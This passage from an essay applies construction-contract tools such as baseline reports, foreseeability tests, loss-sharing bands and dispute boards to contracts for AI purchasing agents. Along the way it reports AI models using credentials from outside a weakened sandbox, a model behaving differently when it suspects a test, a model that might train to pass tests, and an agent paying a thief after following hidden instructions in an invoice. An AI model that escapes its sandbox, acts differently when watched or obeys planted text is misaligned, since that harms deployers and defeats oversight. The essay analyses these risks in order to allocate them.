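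These documents are closer to a tunnel's data report than to its baseline report. They describe how a general model behaved in the developer's own tests, but the retailer needs to know about an agent with particular tools and permissions. Some of their conclusions are also too vague for a contract. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk, roughly the risk of harm from the model's own misbehavior, as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The rating is useful to someone choosing a model, but a retailer could not prove that an agent's behavior exceeded that level.

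### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and tested whether models would use credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

The retailer can better estimate its yearly incidents by multiplying the number of tasks that give the model an opportunity to break out by the share of those opportunities it takes. Applying the test's 3.1 percent rate to all 500,000 tasks gives 15,500 incidents a year, which is far too high because every test scenario gave the model an opportunity and most purchasing tasks would not.

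| Tasks with outside credentials in reach | Mythos 5.2, at 3.1 percent | Mythos 5, at 39 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (5,000 a year) | 155 incidents | 1,950 incidents |
| 1 in 10,000 (50 a year) | 1 or 2 incidents | About 20 incidents |

The deployer's systems determine how many opportunities there are, and the model determines how often the agent takes one. Each side can therefore state the number it is better able to know. The deployer's number may be less reliable, as the token at PocketOS suggests.

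Even the model's share may differ in real use. The rate could be too high because testers choose scenarios likely to cause trouble, or too low if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. Suspicion probably doesn't explain all of the improvement since Mythos 5, because Opus 5.5 voiced it less often and had a similar rate of 3.3 percent. But a model may suspect a test without saying so.

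The parties can therefore use a test rate in the contract as evidence that one version of the agent is safer than another under the same conditions. They should not use it to predict the number of incidents unless they have checked it against the agent's real work.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agent opens no credit accounts in the vendor's 3,000 simulated tasks. If the tasks are independent and the true rate is *p* per task, the chance of seeing no accounts is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.1 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, the test rules out rates above about 0.1 percent but not lower ones. Over a year's 500,000 tasks, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 500 accounts.

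The test cannot rule out 500 accounts, though the retailer should not expect that many. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. To show that the rate is no higher than one account a year, the vendor would need 1.5 million clean runs, as many tasks as the agent handles in three years. The runs would also have to vary, because repeating one easy task thousands of times proves very little.

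Testing is therefore a poor way to price rare, expensive failures. The parties would do better to agree on a baseline of zero for these, as Crossrail did with bombs, and to remove the agent's technical ability to open accounts.

### When 35 failures are more than bad luck

For more common failures, the parties can compare the number that occur in use with the baseline. Suppose the retailer counts 35 wrong orders in a year when the baseline was 20. If wrong orders are independent and the true average is 20, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* in a year as e^−20 × 20^*k* / *k*!. Summing over 35 and every higher number gives a 0.15 percent chance of at least 35 wrong orders, or about one year in 670, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the increase.

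This calculation treats the 20 as exact, but the vendor may have estimated it from very little data. Suppose it came from two mistakes in 50,000 earlier tasks. Adding the 35 in the retailer's 500,000 tasks makes 37 mistakes. If the agent's true mistake rate never changed, each mistake had a 1 in 11 chance of falling in the earlier period. The chance that no more than two did is about 33 percent, so the agent may have been this unreliable all along.

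The retailer does not need to know which explanation is right. It paid a price based on 20 mistakes, and the vendor offered that number on thin evidence, so the vendor should bear the risk that it was too low. The statistics are more useful for setting a margin before signing, so that an ordinary bad year does not start a dispute. The table shows how often a trigger of 30 mistakes would be reached.

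| True yearly average | Chance of 30 or more mistakes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2 percent |
| 30 | 52 percent |
| 40 | 96 percent |

This trigger would rarely penalize a vendor whose agent performed as described, and it would nearly always catch a doubling of the rate. But it would miss a 50 percent increase almost half the time. A lower trigger would catch more of those increases and produce more false alarms.

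The weakest assumption is that mistakes are independent of one another. One faulty price list could cause 15 wrong orders in an afternoon, so 35 mistakes might be 20 ordinary ones and 15 with a single cause. At Crossrail, the 132 valid claims fall to 102 if repeated occurrences of the same problem count once. The retailer may also find more mistakes because it has started to check more orders. The parties should therefore agree at the start on how to count mistakes and how thoroughly to check for them.

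### When the model changes

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*) and had replaced it twice by 9 November. A one-year contract could easily outlast several versions of the model behind the agent.

The simplest protection is to freeze the agent's version until both sides accept a new one. But a frozen agent keeps its faults, and a customer that stayed on Mythos 5 would have missed the fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent. Updates can also make things worse, as Anthropic's assessments of Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 show. Developers also retire old models, so a vendor can promise a frozen version only as long as its supplier offers it.

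Before an update, the vendor can repeat the earlier tests on the new version. This works well for common failures. In 150 scenarios, a model that fails 39 percent of the time would fail about 58 times and one that fails 3.1 percent of the time would fail about five times, so the difference would be obvious. But the tests are unlikely to reveal a change in rare failures. At the baseline rate for wrong orders, 3,000 test tasks would produce an average of 0.12 mistakes, or 0.24 if the new version were twice as bad, so both versions would probably pass without a mistake. The retailer should therefore also start the new version on a small share of its orders and compare the results with the old version's.

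Each change then needs a new baseline, which both sides accept before the new version is deployed. The vendor could install an urgent security fix immediately, but the old baseline should remain in force until the parties agree on a new one. Otherwise the vendor could remove the deployer's protection by updating the agent. Likewise, if the deployer gives the agent new permissions, the vendor should not be held to figures it measured without them.

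### Why developers may refuse

Developers have good reasons to keep test results out of their contracts. If every weakness in a system card could support a claim, they might publish fewer weaknesses, and everyone would know less about the models. The Emerald Book suggests keeping the full data in a low-ranking document and putting only a few chosen statements in the baseline. The vendor should still have to disclose known serious failures, just as public owners have to disclose what they know about the ground.

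A developer may also object that a test result is a measurement, not a promise about the future. Crossrail faced the same difficulty and stated in its reports that the baselines were neither geotechnical fact nor a warranty. They only determined whether a contractor could make a claim. A vendor could use similar wording and cap its payments, so that an inaccurate baseline leads to a known cost rather than an accusation of breach.

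Vendors are right that their results depend on the customer's data and permissions, which is a reason to describe those conditions in the baseline. For an inexpensive subscription, a customer can reasonably expect at most a standard baseline for typical use.

The hardest objection to answer is that a number in a contract gives the developer a reason to train for the test. A model might learn to leave credentials alone in a familiar sandbox and still take them elsewhere. Keeping some tests secret or having an outsider run them would help, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could defeat both measures. The parties should therefore give failures in real use more weight than test results once they have a long enough record of real use.

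## Defining which behavior counts as unforeseeable

A baseline can be used to settle a claim about any behavior it mentions, but an agent may also do something it doesn't cover. The contract then needs a test for whether the parties should have allowed for that behavior. English courts have applied such tests to bad ground in construction disputes for decades, and their decisions suggest that the most familiar wording would often leave the deployer with the loss.

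### Three tests from construction contracts

Clause 4.12 of FIDIC's main construction contracts compensates a contractor for physical conditions that are "unforeseeable". Glover's *Unforeseeable ground conditions and proceeding regularly and diligently* quotes the older definition, "not reasonably foreseeable by an experienced contractor" by the date for submitting the bid. The 2017 edition moved the cut-off to the base date, 28 days before bids are due, so a contractor does not have to reprice its bid for information that emerges after that date.

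Clause 60.1(12) of NEC4, the current NEC contract, compensates the contractor for a condition if an experienced contractor would have judged, at the contract date, that it had "such a small chance of occurring" that allowing for it would have been unreasonable. Osborne Clarke's *Expect the unexpected* (2015) calls this approach, which the previous edition also used, more nuanced than FIDIC's. Because the test is how likely the condition was, a contractor can have thought of it and still recover. But NEC4 pays only for the difference between the condition the contractor encountered and the one it should have allowed for.

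A contract can also list specific events, whether or not they were foreseeable. Under another NEC4 clause, a contractor that finds something of historical interest is compensated for following the client's instructions about it, even if everyone knew that the site was a Roman cemetery. A list is the easiest test to apply, but it doesn't cover events that its drafters forgot.

The FIDIC and NEC tests become more alike if a court reads "foreseeable" in the contractor's favour. Linde-Arias and colleagues quote Max Abrahamson's 1979 argument that an experienced contractor "will know that anything can happen", so only a substantial risk should defeat a claim. Slocombe, a solicitor writing in Building, takes a stricter view of the ICE contract, a British engineering form with a test like FIDIC's. On that view, if a contractor has read a report that alerts it to a problem, the problem is foreseeable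 even if it is unlikely.

### What courts expect of an experienced contractor

The Spanish contractor Obrascon agreed to build a road and tunnel at Gibraltar's airport under a FIDIC contract. An environmental statement given to bidders estimated that the site contained 10,000 cubic meters of contaminated soil. After the work, the court preferred an estimate of 15,243 cubic meters, although Obrascon had made the soil hard to measure by piling clean and contaminated material together.

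The trial judge, Robert Akenhead, rejected Obrascon's claim in 2014. He thought an experienced contractor would have expected an amount "very substantially above" the estimate, as CMS's *Physical conditions, suspension and termination under the FIDIC Conditions* reports. Bidders also had a study describing centuries of military use, with a plan showing a rifle range where the tunnel would go. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015 and, according to Glover, held that a contractor "cannot simply accept someone else's interpretation of the data" and must allow for a possible worst case.

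Another English court followed the same approach later that year in Van Oord v Allseas, which concerned a gas pipeline in Shetland. The contractor had planned to lay the pipe beside a stone road 8 meters wide, but it met deeper peat than the survey showed and built an embankment 13.5 meters wide instead. The judge said that ground investigations are completely accurate only at the points tested and that an experienced contractor has to fill in the gaps. One of the contractor's witnesses admitted he had expected pockets of deep peat. The court doubted the contractor's witnesses, so the lack of expert evidence about what others would have foreseen also weakened its claim, according to CMS's *Ground conditions and notice provisions*.

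These decisions weaken the position of a deployer that relies on a vendor's figures under a FIDIC-style test. Suppose the vendor estimates 20 wrong orders a year and the retailer gets 35, which is 75 percent more than the estimate, compared with 52 percent in Obrascon. A court could well decide that a careful retailer would have treated the estimate as one opinion and allowed for more wrong orders. The contract should therefore use the baseline alone to decide claims about behavior the baseline covers, and apply the foreseeability test only to other behavior.

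### Ground that fails only under load

Some agents behave normally until a certain combination of circumstances arises. The closest construction precedent is Humber Oil v Harbour and General, a 1991 Court of Appeal case under the ICE contract. The contractor was using a jack-up barge, which stands on legs that rest on the seabed. The seabed gave way under one leg and the barge capsized, becoming a total loss.

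HKA's *Unforeseeable Ground Conditions in Construction Claims* (2023) explains that the arbitrator considered the soil foreseeable, but not how it behaved under that load. The employer objected that a physical condition must already be there, as rock is, and that stress is not. The court rejected this argument, and Judge Nourse reasoned that "you cannot dissociate the nature of ground" from the load on it, because without a load nobody can predict how the ground will behave. The contractor recovered its extra payment. The employer then tried to reclaim that money in *Humber Oil Terminal Trustee Limited v Owners of Ship Sivand* (1998) from the owners of the ship whose damage to the harbor had made the work necessary.

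Under the court's reasoning, a vendor could not defeat a claim by showing that it had supplied the promised version of its model and that every part worked. The retailer's agent had bought stock without trouble until there was a shortage, much as the seabed was sound until the barge stood on it. A definition of unforeseeable behavior should therefore cover what the agent does in particular conditions.

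But the comparison has a limit. Another judge in the same case, Judge Parker, imagined soil that is known to carry 1,000 tonnes safely but settles under 300. That failure shows the soil had a hidden fault, whereas settling under 2,000 tonnes would not. In the sample baseline for the purchasing agent, the vendor listed shortages at several suppliers as untested. A retailer that used the agent in such a shortage anyway was going beyond what the agent was known to handle, so it would have a much weaker argument from Humber Oil than a retailer whose agent opened 40 credit accounts in an ordinary week.

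### The experienced deployer

Road builders can have years of experience, but few retailers have used purchasing agents for long, so a court would have to imagine an experienced deployer. It might imagine a large company with its own AI security team, and a small retailer would then lose claims over behavior it had never heard of. Asking what an experienced vendor would have foreseen would be no better, because vendors see failures across all their customers, and a deployer could lose its claim because of something only the vendor knew.

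The contract can instead define an experienced deployer as a business of similar size that has used agents for similar work. It also needs to specify what information that business would have. A standard contract for process plants, described in CMS's *Stuck In The Mud*, counts whatever the contractor knew or could have learned from a visual inspection or reasonable inquiry. A deployer can inspect its own permissions, but it can only ask questions about the model because it cannot look inside. If it asks the vendor in writing how the agent behaves in a shortage and gets a vague answer, it should be in a stronger position later.

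A court may find a problem foreseeable based on documents that nobody read. In ABP v Hydro Soil Services, a quay wall was weaker than the contractor had expected. The relevant facts were in documents at the owner's office, but the contractor had asked to see only a few of them. The judge held that the weakness was foreseeable. System cards can run to hundreds of pages, and under this approach a small deployer might be responsible for knowing everything in them. A fairer rule would count a problem as foreseeable only if the vendor has listed it for this use of the agent.

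The deployer should also record what it has allowed for. Linde-Arias and colleagues note that FIDIC's contracts let the engineer who assesses a claim consider evidence of what the contractor foresaw when it bid. The retailer could attach a page to the contract stating that its budget covers 20 wrong orders a year and no borrowing. That page would be better evidence than a manager's memory two years later, though it would not prove what other retailers would have expected.

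### The cut-off date

What an experienced deployer can foresee depends on when it signs the contract, because new incidents keep appearing. Clifford Chance published its list of likely agent losses, including wrong orders to suppliers, in February 2026. A retailer that signed after that could no longer say that it had no such list.

If the cut-off for foreseeability is the day of signing, later incidents don't count against the deployer, so the vendor bears a growing share of known risks at a price set before anyone knew about them. If the cut-off is the day of the loss, later incidents do count, and one news report about another retailer's agent could remove the deployer's protection before the deployer has had time to change anything.

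A reasonable compromise is to reset the date whenever both parties accept a new baseline. They can then discuss what has happened since the last one and change the price or the permissions. An update that the vendor installs without the other party's agreement should change neither the date nor the baseline.

### Small chances over many tasks

The NEC test suits a deployer better than FIDIC's because it can cover a risk that people could imagine but could not sensibly pay for. But it was written for a single excavation, and an agent may repeat a task 500,000 times a year. If an agent has a probability *p* of wiping a data store on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one wipe in a year is about 1 − e^(−500,000*p*).

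| Chance per task | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | More than 99 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 39 percent |
| 1 in 10 million | 5 percent |

All three chances look tiny per task, so the contract has to specify the period over which they are measured. It could also set a threshold, such as 10 percent in a contract year. That would be clearer than "such a small chance", which one critic quoted by Linde-Arias and colleagues considers far from practical.

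A threshold does not help much if nobody knows the rate. In the earlier data-deletion example, the parties' best guesses ranged from the top row of this table to the bottom one. The deployer should clearly have allowed for a deletion at the top rate, but could reasonably have ignored the possibility at the bottom rate. The test then depends on the number the parties could not agree on when they set the price, and whoever has to prove that number will probably lose. The vendor should usually bear the burden of proof because it has records from many customers.

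### When a general warning makes behavior foreseeable

If a vendor's general warning that its agent may act unexpectedly made every mistake foreseeable, a clause about unforeseeable behavior would never pay anything.

Courts have often avoided that result. In a South African case, Compagnie Interafricaine v South African Transport Services, a report told bidders for a long tunnel to expect poor rock along 2 percent of its length. It warned that conditions might vary and that the contractor still had to make its own assessment. In the end, 35 percent of the ground turned out to be very poor. The appeal court accepted that the contractor should have included a safety margin, but thought it unlikely that any such margin would have come close to covering the difference. The actual quantity was more than 17 times the estimate, compared with only about one and a half times in Obrascon.

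This resembles how US courts treat disclaimers under the differing site conditions clause. Courts have sometimes enforced narrow disclaimers about matters such as rock hardness or the water table level, according to the National Academy of Construction's *Managing the Risk of Subsurface Conditions* (2022).

A warning should therefore count if it gives the reader something to act on. "The agent may act unexpectedly" leaves a retailer no precaution except not using the agent. "When three suppliers were out of stock, the agent applied for credit in 4 of 500 tests" lets the retailer block credit applications or ask for a lower price. A vendor may fairly reply that it issued the general warning because it knew nothing more specific. But that is a reason for the parties to discuss who should bear an unknown risk, and a sentence in the documentation is no substitute for that discussion.

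Parties should define unforeseeable behavior in the contract rather than leave it to a court, because Obrascon shows how much a judge may expect a business to infer from a few facts. They can state that a general warning does not make any particular behavior foreseeable.

### A test that uses the agent's own predictions

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts also consider what the AI system itself predicted. This is a method for judging fault after an accident, not a contract clause. A court would examine the goals the system's makers built into it, its ability to predict the results of its actions, and its safeguards.

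The court would find no fault if a reasonable developer could not have predicted the behavior and weak safeguards did not make it possible. A footnote adds that behavior is unforeseeable only if neither the developer's reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions "flagged the risk". So if the purchasing agent had logged a warning that opening a new credit account might exceed its authority, the vendor could not later claim that the behavior was unforeseeable. The better a system predicts risks, the more its developer has to monitor and act on those predictions.

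This is a sensible way to use evidence that only AI systems produce, but it would be a poor trigger for a contract clause. If no one were found at fault, the retailer would bear the whole $3.0 million loss. Mukherjee and Chang intend this result because they want to protect developers who acted in good faith. The construction clause, however, was designed to require payment when both parties had been careful and the ground conditions were still unexpected.

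Mukherjee and Chang's idea of foresight may also be too broad. They argue that a developer that trains a system on data about known risks cannot claim ignorance of them. A large language model's training data probably describes most ways a business can lose money, including buying too much on credit. Taken literally, their principle would make almost nothing unforeseeable to the model's developer. They leave its limits to the courts. General warnings create the same problem, except that here it hurts the vendor.

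The system's own warnings also raise practical problems. If an agent flagged 1 percent of its 500,000 tasks a year as risky, it would produce 5,000 warnings, or about 14 a day. After a loss, a lawyer could easily find the warning that mattered, but nobody may have had a good reason to pick it out beforehand. A vendor might also decide to record fewer predictions. Mukherjee and Chang could answer that poor monitoring would count against the vendor as a weak safeguard, but a court would have to notice that predictions were missing.

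A log records what the agent predicted moments before it acted, but foreseeability under the contract depends on what the parties should have priced in when they signed. The logs are therefore more useful for deciding whether somebody could have stopped the loss than for deciding whether it was foreseeable.

### A sample trigger

The draft below combines a list with an NEC-style test for anything not on the list. It is an illustration for the purchasing-agent example, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the governing law.

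1. The vendor bears a loss that the agent causes through an unforeseeable action.
2. An action is unforeseeable if Schedule 1 lists it. Any other action is unforeseeable unless the vendor proves that, on the reference date, an experienced deployer would have put its chance of happening within a year at 10 percent or more.
3. An experienced deployer is a business of similar size that uses agents for similar work. It knows the baseline, the problems that the vendor has listed in Schedule 2, and widely reported incidents.
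4. A warning counts only if it describes the action and the conditions in which it may happen.
5. The reference date is the day on which both parties last accepted a baseline.
6. An action still counts as the agent's if an outsider induced it through material that the agent read.
7. The vendor does not bear a loss that happened because the deployer chose a setting that departs from the baseline.

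Schedule 1 lists opening an account or borrowing, paying anyone not on the approved list, and placing an order above $20,000. Claims about ordinary wrong orders are resolved separately, using the baseline.

### Three losses under the different tests

In the first loss, the familiar one, the agent opens 40 credit accounts during a shortage and costs the retailer $3.0 million. In the second, a thief uses hidden text in an invoice to tell the agent that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent pays the thief $60,000. In the third, a retail employee means to set the order limit at $20,000 but types $200,000, and the agent orders $150,000 of umbrellas. The table shows who would probably bear each loss. The column for a list assumes Schedule 1 with no other rules.

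| Loss | FIDIC test | NEC test | List alone | Sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit accounts | Uncertain | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Hidden instructions | Retailer | Retailer | Vendor | Vendor |
| Mistyped limit | Retailer | Retailer | Vendor | Retailer |

Under the FIDIC test, the vendor would rely on Obrascon to argue that anyone who tells an agent to keep the shelves full should consider what it will do when they are empty. The retailer would rely on the South African case to argue that it might have expected some extra orders, but nothing on this scale. Under the NEC test, the retailer could recover even if it conceded that it might have imagined an agent borrowing money, because the chance looked so small. If the retailer should have allowed $50,000 for excess orders, the vendor would bear the other $2.95 million.

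A list avoids this argument, but only because someone thought to include credit accounts. If the agent had instead placed hundreds of $19,000 orders with approved suppliers, Schedule 1 would not apply, and the claim would depend on the second half of clause 2.

The thief's payment shows the main weakness of any foreseeability test, which is that it decides who bears a loss by how well known the risk was. Security researchers have publicized attacks through hidden instructions since 2022, so an experienced deployer would know about them. The FIDIC and NEC tests would therefore both leave the loss with the retailer, even though the vendor may be able to do more to make the agent resist deception. Under the sample trigger, the vendor pays because the thief was not on the approved list. Vendors will object that they would be insuring their customers against crime, and that one successful attack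 could affect many customers at once. Those are good reasons to limit what vendors pay and to raise their fees, but not to make the retailer bear the loss because the attack was well known.

A plain list produces the wrong answer for the mistyped limit. The order exceeded $20,000, so the vendor would have to pay for the retailer's typing error. Clause 7 prevents this with an exception limited to settings that depart from the baseline. A broader exception would let the vendor avoid nearly every claim, because almost any agent loss depends on some permission the deployer gave.

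Clause 7 would still be hard to apply to a case like PocketOS, even if the baseline had ruled out access to live data. It is debatable whether PocketOS "chose" a setting when it created a token without knowing how much authority the token carried. Replacing "chose" with "controlled" would put such a loss on the deployer. That seems fair if the deployer could have found the token with an ordinary check, but less fair if the service that issued the token made its authority hard to see.

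## Fixing what is paid and how a claim is decided

Under the sample trigger, the vendor bears any loss from an unforeseeable action. Read literally, that means the full $3.0 million in the purchasing-agent example, more than most vendors would accept for a fee of $400,000 a year. The parties can instead agree that the vendor pays a smaller amount or a share of the loss, and specify what the retailer has to do to claim it.

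### Four ways to set the amount

Under a full indemnity, the vendor pays everything. This suits claims by outsiders best, because a supplier with a valid claim can demand the full sum from the retailer whatever the vendor has agreed to pay. It suits the retailer's own losses less well, because a retailer that expects full payment has little reason to limit them.

A repair-cost clause covers only the cost of undoing what the agent did, such as restoring a database or returning goods. It is the closest of the four to the construction clause, and the vendor can check the invoices. In the example, it would cover only the $1.8 million of unwanted stock.

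A higher cap for losses caused by agents is the easiest change to make to an ordinary software contract. Mayer Brown warns that fees may be modest compared with the harm an agent can do, so the parties should base the cap on the likely loss rather than on a multiple of the fee. The main drawback of a cap is that the vendor's liability stops abruptly at the limit. If the cap is $2.0 million and no exclusions apply, the vendor pays every dollar up to that amount and nothing above it. The retailer then has little reason to keep a loss from growing while it is below the cap, and the vendor has little reason to do so once the loss exceeds it.

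The parties can avoid this by dividing the loss into bands and sharing each band in a different proportion.

### Sharing the loss in bands

Florida's transportation department divided the risk of extra ground costs into bands for the Port of Miami Tunnel, which runs under a shipping channel through unpredictable ground. According to the Infra Insight Blog's *Port of Miami Tunnel*, the department knew that if it shifted all the ground risk to the private sector, either nobody would bid or bids would be far higher. The private company responsible for the tunnel therefore agreed to pay the first $10 million of extra ground costs, the department the next $150 million, and the company the next $20 million. According to Meridiam (2018), the company's main investor, either side could end the contract or negotiate a new split if the costs went above that total.

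The builders then found voids full of semi-liquid slurry, some the size of a city block. The contract allowed for 8,000 cubic yards of grout, but the builders needed another 250,000. According to the Global Infrastructure Hub's *Port of Miami Tunnel*, the two sides could not agree on the cause of the claim or its value. A board of independent experts decided that the company was entitled to payment, and the parties negotiated the amount. Tunnels and Tunnelling reports that the company asked for $67.5 million and settled for $58.5 million. The bands set who would pay for each layer of cost, but not whether the ground qualified or what the extra work was worth.

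Suppose the retailer bears the first $100,000 of a loss, the vendor bears 80 percent of the next $1 million, and they split the rest equally.

| Part of the $3.0 million loss | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| First $0.1 million | $0 | $0.1 million |
| Next $1.0 million | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Remaining $1.9 million | $0.95 million | $0.95 million |
| Total | $1.75 million | $1.25 million |

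Under standard terms, the vendor would pay at most $0.4 million, and only after the retailer proved a breach. With the bands, the retailer recovers more than four times that amount and has to prove only that the trigger applies.

The first band keeps minor losses out of the claims process. The vendor pays most of the second band because it can spread losses of that size over many customers. Above that, the equal split gives both companies a reason to stop a loss from growing. The last band also needs an upper limit, because without one the vendor's share would be unlimited. If the band ends at $5.0 million and the retailer bears everything above that, the vendor never pays more than $2.75 million for one event.

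This calculation applies the bands to the whole loss. If the parties left out lost profit, which is often the hardest part to measure, the vendor would pay $1.4 million. If they kept lost profit in the bands but covered the suppliers' claims with a full indemnity, the vendor would pay $2.0 million. The last version seems the fairest, provided the contract says how to calculate lost profit.

### What the vendor would charge

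To price its share, a vendor needs to know how the agent behaves, where the customer uses it and how much the customer could lose. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for agents, bases its loss estimates on the same information.

If the $3.0 million loss has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the vendor would pay an average of $35,000 a year under the bands. That is 7 cents a task, or nearly 9 percent of the fee. Under the standard cap, it would pay an average of at most $8,000 a year. If the vendor thinks the chance is anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent, its expected cost under the bands runs from $8,750 to $87,500, and it will probably quote a price near the top of that range. The retailer could accept a high charge for the first year if the vendor promises to recalculate it from the agent's record.

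The vendor will also want a yearly limit on what it pays all its customers combined. If a faulty update caused this loss at 100 customers, the vendor's share would be $175 million, more than four years of revenue. With a total limit of $20 million, each customer would receive $200,000, half of what the standard cap allows. The retailer should ask how large the total limit is and how many customers share it.

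### Precautions the retailer must have in place

The bands alone do not give the retailer enough reason to be careful. In the earlier example, reviewing orders cost $20,000 a year and reduced the loss to $0.6 million. Under the bands, that would cut the retailer's share from $1.25 million to $0.2 million. If the vendor's testing has already lowered the yearly chance to 1 percent, the review saves the retailer only $10,500 a year. The contract should therefore make the review, and any other important precaution, a condition of claiming the full amount:

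- **Spending limits.** The bank or the ordering system enforces them, so the agent cannot ignore them as it might ignore an instruction.
- **Approval for irreversible acts.** A person approves each act on an agreed list, such as deleting data or paying into a new bank account.
- **A working stop control.** Staff can halt the agent and cancel its passwords, and they test this every month. If the control fails because the vendor built it badly, the vendor bears the consequences.

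The approval list has to be specific. A duty to approve "all irreversible acts" would defeat nearly every claim, because most serious losses come from an irreversible act that nobody approved. The right list also depends on what the agent does. Mayer Brown says human review may be essential for decisions that affect personnel data but counterproductive for security software that has to react quickly.

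A precaution may be off when a loss occurs without having made any difference to that loss. The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* deals with the same problem in insurance contracts. If a policyholder breaches a term requiring a precaution, the insurer cannot use the breach to refuse or reduce payment if the policyholder shows that it could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a house that has the wrong window lock and suffers a flood, where the insurer should pay for the flood damage.

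Suppose the retailer had switched off its $20,000 limit on single orders, but the agent placed only smaller orders. The limit could not have stopped any of them, so the retailer should keep its claim. If the stop control was broken instead, the retailer might argue that nobody was watching the agent, so nobody would have used the control. This argument would probably fail under the insurance rule, because the policyholder has to show that the breach could not have increased the risk, not just that it did not cause the loss. With a working control, somebody could have stopped the agent after the fifth account.

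Losing the whole claim would be harsh if the precaution would have prevented only part of the loss. The parties could instead apply the bands to the loss that would have remained if the precaution had worked. If the retailer skipped a review that would have kept the loss to $0.6 million, the vendor would pay $0.4 million and the retailer would bear the other $2.6 million. Somebody would have to estimate the smaller loss, and the retailer should have to prove that figure because it skipped the review.

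### Giving notice in time

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's clause, late notice usually defeats a claim only if it harmed the government's position. Two decisions by contract appeal boards show the difference:

- In M. D. Activities (1987), a contractor removing rock from a government quarry found explosive charges that an earlier contractor had left behind. It gave no prompt notice and later claimed for the lost productivity. The board rejected the claim because the government, had it known, could have ended the contract instead of paying.
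- In M & M Builders (1991), a contractor building a post office dug out soft clay before telling the government. A consultant had advised that there was no reasonable alternative, and the government could not point to a cheaper one. The contractor recovered its costs.

Other contracts are stricter. In the Hong Kong Court of Appeal case *Maeda Corporation v. Bauer Hong Kong Ltd* (2020), Bauer, a subcontractor digging walls for a railway tunnel, claimed that it had met more rock than the baseline report indicated. It notified the main contractor in time but described the extra rock as a change to the work. An arbitrator rejected that argument because nobody had ordered a change. He allowed Bauer to rely instead on a clause that gave it a share of whatever the main contractor could recover from the railway company.

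The subcontract required Bauer to state "the contractual basis" of its claim within 28 days of its first notice. The court held that Bauer could not switch to another basis later, even though the main contractor knew the facts and had sent its own notice to the railway company. Bauer could have listed both bases. The main contract, by contrast, allowed payment after a late notice if the delay had not substantially prejudiced the investigation.

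An agent contract should follow the more forgiving approach. The retailer could have five working days to report the facts after it learns of them, and more time to work out which clause applies. Late notice would reduce the payment only by the extra loss that the delay caused. The vendor could also reasonably want a final deadline, because logs expire and it may need to claim against the model developer. Six months would probably be enough for most losses.

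### Preserving the evidence and limiting the loss

After a loss, the deployer should stop the agent first, then copy the logs, and only then start repairs that might overwrite them.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording each component's inputs and outputs, including the agent's standing instructions and the results that tools return. It suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. The log should also show which model answered. A testing tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model a user requested and the one the provider reports.

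The log also has to be trustworthy. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, points out that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. Each party could keep a sealed copy with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change.

Missing logs are hard to replace. In tests for *Auditable Agents* (2026), researchers removed the labels showing which of several agents wrote each part of an output. Their recovery method attributed only about 22 to 24 percent correctly, and other methods at most 4 percent. The contract should therefore provide that if a company loses records it promised to keep, those records are presumed to have supported the other side.

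The retailer also needs some of the vendor's records. Mayer Brown's list includes test results and signs that the agent's behavior is drifting, and the firm recommends that the contract specify the records' format and how long the vendor must keep them. The vendor may object that these records contain trade secrets or other customers' data. It could give the retailer a redacted version and show the full one to an independent expert. The vendor should also have to provide someone who can explain the records, since a retailer may not understand them alone.

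The retailer should have to limit the loss, for example by canceling orders and returning stock, and its reasonable costs of doing so should count as part of the loss. If the retailer spends $50,000 on returns that save $400,000, each company is $175,000 better off under the equal split. In the band where the vendor pays 80 percent, however, the retailer keeps only 20 cents of each dollar it saves, so the contract should impose a duty to limit the loss as well as a financial incentive.

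### Dispute boards

Construction companies often use a dispute board, a panel of independent experts (usually one or three), to settle disagreements before they reach a court or arbitrator. On large projects, the parties often appoint the board at the start, and its members visit the site regularly. Depending on the contract, the board makes recommendations or binding decisions.

The first formal dispute board is generally thought to have served on the second bore of Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel, according to *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025). The state had paid about $50 million in claims on the first bore. The second, which went out to bid in 1975, produced four minor claims, the largest for $550,000.

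Glover also reports on a survey of 231 projects in which dispute boards made 512 decisions. The parties complied immediately with 66 percent of the decisions and took 6 percent to arbitration, where arbitrators overturned seven. The *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024) collected reports of 4,019 boards from 2018 to 2023. Most respondents said litigation or arbitration followed no more than 10 percent of the time. The board's process commonly took 76 to 90 days.

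These surveys probably overstate how well the boards work, because people who use boards are more likely to reply and several respondents may have reported the same board. Glover was also president of a foundation that promotes the boards. Florida's transportation department compared projects and found average cost overruns of 12 percent with a board and 18 percent without one. But its figures imply that the projects with boards were much larger, roughly $14 million each against $8 million, so the boards may not explain the difference. In California, the state accepted 57 percent of the recommendations that went against it, and contractors accepted 44 percent of those that went against them.

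A standing board would be too expensive for the retailer. Respondents to the 2024 survey most often put a board's total cost at no more than 0.5 percent of the project. On a $400,000 contract, that is at most $2,000 a year, which would pay for about one day's work at the most common daily fee of $1,001 to $3,000. The retailer and the vendor could instead name one technical expert in the contract and pay the expert only if they have a dispute. A vendor with many similar customers could fund a shared panel, but the customers should help choose its members, who might otherwise favor the vendor because it keeps hiring them.

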